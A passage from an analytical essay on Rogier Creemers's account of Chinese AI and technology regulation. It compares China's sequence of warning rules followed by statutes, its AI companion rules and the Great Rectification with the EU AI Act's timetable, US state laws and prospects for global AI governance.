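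Almada and Radu doubt that this protects rights well. In product safety, a risk is the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. If a heater has a million users and burns one in 10,000, a regulator can expect about 100 burns and judge how bad they are. Now suppose a city's camera system makes a million people slightly more careful about whom they meet. Nobody has an injury that a regulator could count, and the harm to each person may be close to zero, but the city has become less free. A law that requires companies to measure risks may miss this kind of harm.

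The Act is therefore partly a rule of purpose, since it aims at a working market in trustworthy AI and gives detailed instructions to particular actors. Unlike the algorithm provisions, it binds public authorities, though it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A law can thus serve a purpose and still bind much of the state, so Creemers's two ideas don't always go together.

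Creemers's example of a rule of principle was the right to privacy in European constitutions, and he never said that every European regulation was such a rule. The AI Act ranks below that right, and a court can strike down a provision that violates it. In the Nesta essay, he argues that rights in China are always conditional on not hindering the political programme. EU Cyber Direct says more bluntly that the notion of a fundamental right "does not meaningfully exist in the Chinese legal order". The Chinese constitution does protect personal dignity and the confidentiality of correspondence, as DigiChina's analysis of the privacy law notes, but a citizen has little chance of enforcing either against the police.

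I find no reason in his texts to reject this reply.

It narrows the distinction to a contrast between two constitutional orders, so a reader learns less about how an article of the AI Act differs from an article in the CAC's rules.

### The law in December 2026

The AI Act applies in stages, and the amendment of June 2026 postponed the stage that matters most to this comparison.

| Duties under the AI Act | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
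|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025 | Apply |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Apply |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | August 2026 | Apply |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and many police uses | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 |

The ban on live facial recognition therefore already applies to the police, but most of the Act's detailed duties for other high-risk police systems do not yet apply. Until they do, people in Europe depend mainly on data protection law and their constitutional rights, which Creemers identified as the difference from China.

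The postponement also weakens his forecast to Kalavinka Advisors that the Act would do a lot to harmonise Europe's approach, including on intellectual property. The Act does fairly little on copyright. It requires makers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but it does not settle who owns what a model produces.

California's SB 53 on serious risks from large AI models has been in force since January 2026, and New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. A Texas law, also in force since January 2026, forbids government agencies from using AI for social scoring, so at least one American AI law directly restricts government. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring, but postponed it before it took effect. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department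 to challenge state AI laws in court.

Congress has still not passed a general AI law. Three proposals from its members would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Creemers's unqualified "Not in the United States" is out of date for the country as a whole, but still nearly true of federal legislation.

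## What he thinks Western policymakers can learn

In the Kalavinka interview, Creemers makes three points that European policymakers could act on, only one of them mainly about China. He does not seem to have written a list of lessons from China for Western governments. Readers can infer other lessons from his account of Chinese practice, but he does not advise Europe or the United States to copy it. In *The Great Rectification*, Creemers (2023) does see "comparative potential" in China's campaign to regulate its platforms, but as a subject for research on platforms worldwide.

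### Three points for Europe

Kalavinka Advisors asked how anyone could regulate AI when the tools that gather its training data do not distinguish between public, private and copyrighted material. Creemers answered that people had similarly assumed the early internet's technology made regulation impossible and undesirable. Governments have since regulated the internet, and he thinks there is often a strong case for doing so. Regulation makes some things harder or impossible, which he calls "the price you pay". He expects the same to happen slowly with AI.

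He does not mention China in that answer, though few countries show more clearly that a government can control the internet, or how much harm that can do. He also says that rules on content date from a time when content was expensive to make, which is why copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death, whereas content is now almost unlimited. He expects more reliable online identities within a decade, a modern version of public broadcasting rules, and clear labels on AI-generated content. China has required such labels since September 2025. Singer and Sheehan (2025) report in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that it also planned digital IDs, which would give companies less information about their users and the government more. A European government that wanted to give companies less information without collecting more itself would need a different design.

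Second, he argues that Europe's future in AI depends less on fragmented regulation than on finance, market incentives and data. He describes how China's new National Data Administration was then studying property rights, pricing and insurance for data markets, and how companies could use more government data. Public computing centres were meant to make AI cheaper for small firms. When DeepSeek's model appeared a year later, Kroet and Khatsenkova (2025) reported in *Is DeepSeek a wake up call for Europe's AI innovators?* that experts thought regulation need not hinder innovation. That view fits his argument, but Chinese regulators had softened their rules on generative AI before DeepSeek succeeded, so its success is weak evidence about the effects of strict rules.

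The third point is that knowledge of China in the EU is "lamentable". Europe has not invested seriously in long-term research, he says, and is now "scrambling to get even basic information". His own field would benefit from such investment, but he also has a good example. Foreign media mostly traced the platform campaign to Xi Jinping's anger at Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who had belittled financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. In The China Story's *The Dreary and the Dramatic*, Creemers replies that legislators had begun drafting the Personal Information Protection Law in 2018. In 2019, the State Council published a list of abuses by platforms and named the ministries that would deal with them.

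Anyone who read those documents could have expected tighter rules, though Creemers concedes that they could not have known how forcefully regulators would act. It is also easier to identify the right documents in hindsight. Still, a European government could apply this lesson without changing any laws.

### From warning to statute

Readers are most likely to infer that rules should change as a problem grows. Creemers told Schoenmakers that China can be "more agile" because it regulates for particular purposes. A practice that did little harm when a platform had 100 million users may need new rules once it has a billion.

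In the process he describes, the Chinese government first holds back. His Chinese contacts had told him that it was afraid of stifling a young industry and would wait until companies were robust enough to withstand regulation, by which time officials would know what they wanted to regulate. A ministry then issues rules with low fines, as a warning to companies to change how they do business. Eventually the legislature puts the rules into a statute, and the penalties "can be huge".

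Creemers's example is data protection. In 2013 the industry ministry issued rules on the personal data of telephone and internet users, with a maximum fine of 30,000 yuan. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. A company with a turnover of 100 billion yuan could face a fine of 5 billion yuan, more than 160,000 times the old maximum. His summary simplifies the history, because the legislature also passed a short decision on online data in 2012 and a Cybersecurity Law in 2016, but the penalties did rise roughly as he says.

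In a forum published by DigiChina (2023), Creemers recalls the collapse of China's peer-to-peer lending industry, in which apps matched savers with borrowers. Investors, many of them ordinary people, lost about 800 billion yuan. He mentions the collapse to explain why regulators became nervous about other financial apps, but it is also a reason not to let every new industry grow before regulating it.

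### What the Great Rectification cost

Creemers identifies six goals in the Great Rectification, which ran from 2020 to 2022: managing economic risk, controlling content, responding to social concerns, correcting market imbalances, limiting foreign risks and supporting technological development. He rejects the usual term "tech crackdown". He points out in DigiChina that the campaign barely touched robotics, semiconductors or biotech, and that venture capital investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021. He also thinks "crackdown" wrongly implies that the old conditions will return. He compares the regulation to safety requirements for cars, which do not exist to stop people driving.

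The damage was still considerable. Creemers says Chinese fintech companies lost more than $2 trillion in market value, although he adds that nearly all the listed ones trade outside mainland China, so many of those who lost money were foreign shareholders. Online tutoring companies had to become non-profits, which destroyed most of their business. An analyst at the research firm Rhodium Group, writing in the same forum, cites data showing that growth in new hiring at the largest platform companies was down 50% in December 2021 from a year earlier.

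Creemers told Kalavinka Advisors that the government did not seem to regret the new rules but recognised that it had introduced them disruptively and should not do so again. As signs of this, he cited the official's dismissal over the draft rules on online games and some softening of the "very onerous" rules on sending data abroad. He expected the tone to change more than the substance.

Others thought the doubts went deeper. An analyst at the consultancy Trivium China noted in the DigiChina forum that in January 2023 the legislature had invited a professor who told lawmakers that stifling platforms held back the digital economy. Zhang (2021) had already warned in *Agility Over Stability* that the sudden change of policy was itself creating risks for social welfare and investment. Caixin Global (2025) reported that by January 2025 a relatively relaxed phase had ended and regulators were again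 examining platforms' prices, employment practices and algorithms. Creemers was right that the rules would stay.

### The sequence and China's AI rules

Creemers predicted in 2021 that the algorithm provisions would enter legislation "in the not-too-distant future", perhaps through the consumer protection law. The Personal Information Protection Law already contained the ban on unfair pricing, forbidding companies to use automated decisions to set unreasonably different prices. In 2024 the State Council added a similar ban to its regulations under the consumer protection law, close to what he had predicted.

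For AI more generally, regulators keep adding rules of the second kind, with low fines or none. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, lists most of them. The legislature has dealt with AI mainly in laws on other subjects. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) mentions a chapter on autonomous vehicles in a draft revision of the road traffic law, and AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026) describes another such draft.

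| Measure | Rank | Stage | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content labelling | Agency rule | In force since September 2025 | Visible labels and hidden markers in the file |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Statute | Added in 2025 | The state must support AI and supervise its risks; no detailed duties for companies |
| Ethics review | Agency rule | In force since March 2026 | Internal committees, with outside experts for some high-risk work |
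| AI companions | Agency rule | In force since July 2026 | Limits on emotional dependence; fines up to 200,000 yuan |
| Cyberbullying law | Statute | Draft, July 2026 | Includes abuse that uses AI |
| Road traffic law | Statute | Draft revision, August 2026 | Chapter on autonomous vehicles |
| General AI law | Statute | No official draft | Unknown |

The State Council announced work on a general AI law in 2023, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). The legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, and two groups of scholars have published their own drafts. On 4 November 2026, after a press conference at China's planning agency, the business magazine Caixin reported that China would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive law. There was still no official text.

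So China has not yet taken the last step for AI, nearly five years after the algorithm provisions took effect. This does not refute Creemers, since he gave no date and data protection took eight years to get from the 2013 rules to the 2021 law. The drafts on traffic and bullying fit another of his predictions. He told Schoenmakers that technology was becoming part of every economic and social process, so it would be "less and less informative to talk about tech regulation" as a separate subject. He called this the "Great Integration".

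The first step, waiting for the industry to mature, fits AI less well, because the CAC published its draft on generative AI only a month after Baidu released its Ernie chatbot to a limited group of invited users. Singer and Sheehan instead think Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosen it when they feel behind. If they are right, the government delayed the general law and softened the generative AI measures for the same reason, to let Chinese companies catch up. Their account explains the record since 2022 better than a steady progression does. It also makes China's agility less attractive as a model, because a rule may change even when the problem it addresses has not.

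### A small fine and 345 million users

The rules on AI companions come closest to following the sequence. Roeingh's *Love, Simulated* (2026) puts the Chinese market for these chatbots at about 50 billion yuan in 2025 and cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% showed signs of dependence on AI. The CAC and four other agencies issued the rules in April 2026. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner. They must send a reminder to any user who has chatted for two hours without a break, and notify a guardian or emergency contact when someone's life is in danger.

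The fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if a breach endangers life or health and causes harm. The State Council set these limits for ministry rules in 2021, so by Creemers's account this is still only a warning. Companies took the warning seriously. Tencent closed its companion service two weeks before the rules took effect on 15 July, and Alibaba closed its own that day. ByteDance gave users of Doubao, an app with about 345 million monthly users, three months to move their companions' data to another of its apps. Some people lost characters they had talked to for years, including imitations of dead relatives.

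The maximum fine of 200,000 yuan is too small to explain this. Regulators can also suspend a service and summon a company's legal representative, and app stores have to check compliance. The companies probably also expected harsher treatment if they resisted. In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the American operator of the companion app Replika €5 million under general privacy law, nearly 200 times the Chinese maximum at the exchange rate Roeingh uses.

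### Reusable tools and lenient rules

Matt Sheehan draws a more explicit lesson from China than Creemers does. In DigiChina, he notes that the generative AI draft covered almost the same products as the deep synthesis provisions, which were only three months old. Regulators had written those provisions with deepfakes in mind and needed new rules for chatbots. He compares this to whack-a-mole. Reusing the existing algorithm filing system let them write the second set quickly. He concludes that separate rules for each application need "constant tending and updating", and that the work gets faster as regulators gain experience.

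Later developments support both points. The companion rules again require security assessments, including at launch and when a service passes a million registered users. Meanwhile, the CAC has drafted another set of rules, for digital virtual humans. In *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance*, O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan (2023) recommend combining common tools for all AI with specific requirements for each use. The EU already does some of this by leaving the details of its general law to standards bodies.

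Zhang is more sceptical about what the rules achieve, arguing in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the generative AI measures and local AI laws give the public little protection. Their main effect is to signal to companies and officials that the state wants the industry to grow, and to help them coordinate. The Chinese government also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to be strict. Zhang thinks that this may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but that regulators may fall behind and fail to prevent accidents.

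The article dates from 2024, and the companion rules are hard to call lenient. But they do not threaten the models themselves, and Alibaba and ByteDance could drop a feature without giving up their chatbots. Zhang's argument may therefore still hold for the part of the industry the government cares about most. It also complicates Creemers's second point, because regulation and industrial support in China are partly the same policy.

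### What could work elsewhere

In a 2025 article for a Dutch law journal, Creemers presents Chinese technology law both as part of a wider culture of government and as a response to problems other countries share. Other countries can borrow China's answers to those problems more easily than the culture that makes the answers work.

A filing system looks fairly easy to borrow. A parliament could require companies to tell a regulator how they trained a model, while protecting their trade secrets and letting them appeal to a court. Western countries can also adopt specific protections. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed an EU KIDS Act that would require providers to avoid simulating relationships likely to make minors emotionally dependent. Roeingh notes that China's rules are broader and also protect elderly people. The Chinese duty to detect a user's distress would be harder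 to adopt, because companies have to monitor very private conversations to fulfil it, and Europeans could challenge that monitoring in court.

The warning stage is even harder to copy. A small fine works as a warning only if companies believe that a larger one will follow. In the United States, a new president can reverse an agency's actions, as O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan show with the rules on explaining automated credit decisions. A company that dislikes a warning may therefore wait for the next election. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan also observe that some Chinese requirements are so vague that they mainly transfer power from companies to regulators. When the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi more than $1 billion, it withheld a full explanation, citing national security. A European court would normally expect a regulator to give reasons for such a fine.

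Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* attributes China's speed in regulating AI to a government "free from the burden of compromise". That is only partly true, since companies and scholars won changes to the draft rules on generative AI. But much of this bargaining happens in private, and people without influence have few ways to take part. Western legislatures could still write laws that require a review every two years or let a regulator update technical details. This would give them some of the agility Creemers describes, though at a slower pace, while preserving the right to challenge the result.

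### Little prospect of global rules

Creemers is doubtful about a comprehensive global regime but not about technical standards, where Chinese companies are increasingly successful. He thinks their motive is largely commercial, because a company earns money when a standard includes its patents, though European governments often see a power grab. He also thinks China's diplomats are at a disadvantage because they have to present a story that pleases Beijing but leaves little room for other countries. Developing countries may still see China as an example to follow and a source of good, cheap infrastructure.

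China has since tried to build its own institution. Kynge (2026) writes in *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* that China wants to set the rules for how people use AI. On 6 November 2026, Chinese lawmakers ratified an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (People's Daily, 2026).

His remark that China and Western states hardly interacted on governance was too strong even in early 2024. Chinese representatives had attended the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023, as Singer and Sheehan note. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks stalled, partly because the Americans had brought technical experts to discuss safety and the Chinese diplomats had other priorities. Around the start of 2025, 16 companies in China made voluntary safety commitments much like those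 that companies from around the world had made in Seoul. But a cooperation organisation is still a long way from binding rules that China, the EU and the US all accept.
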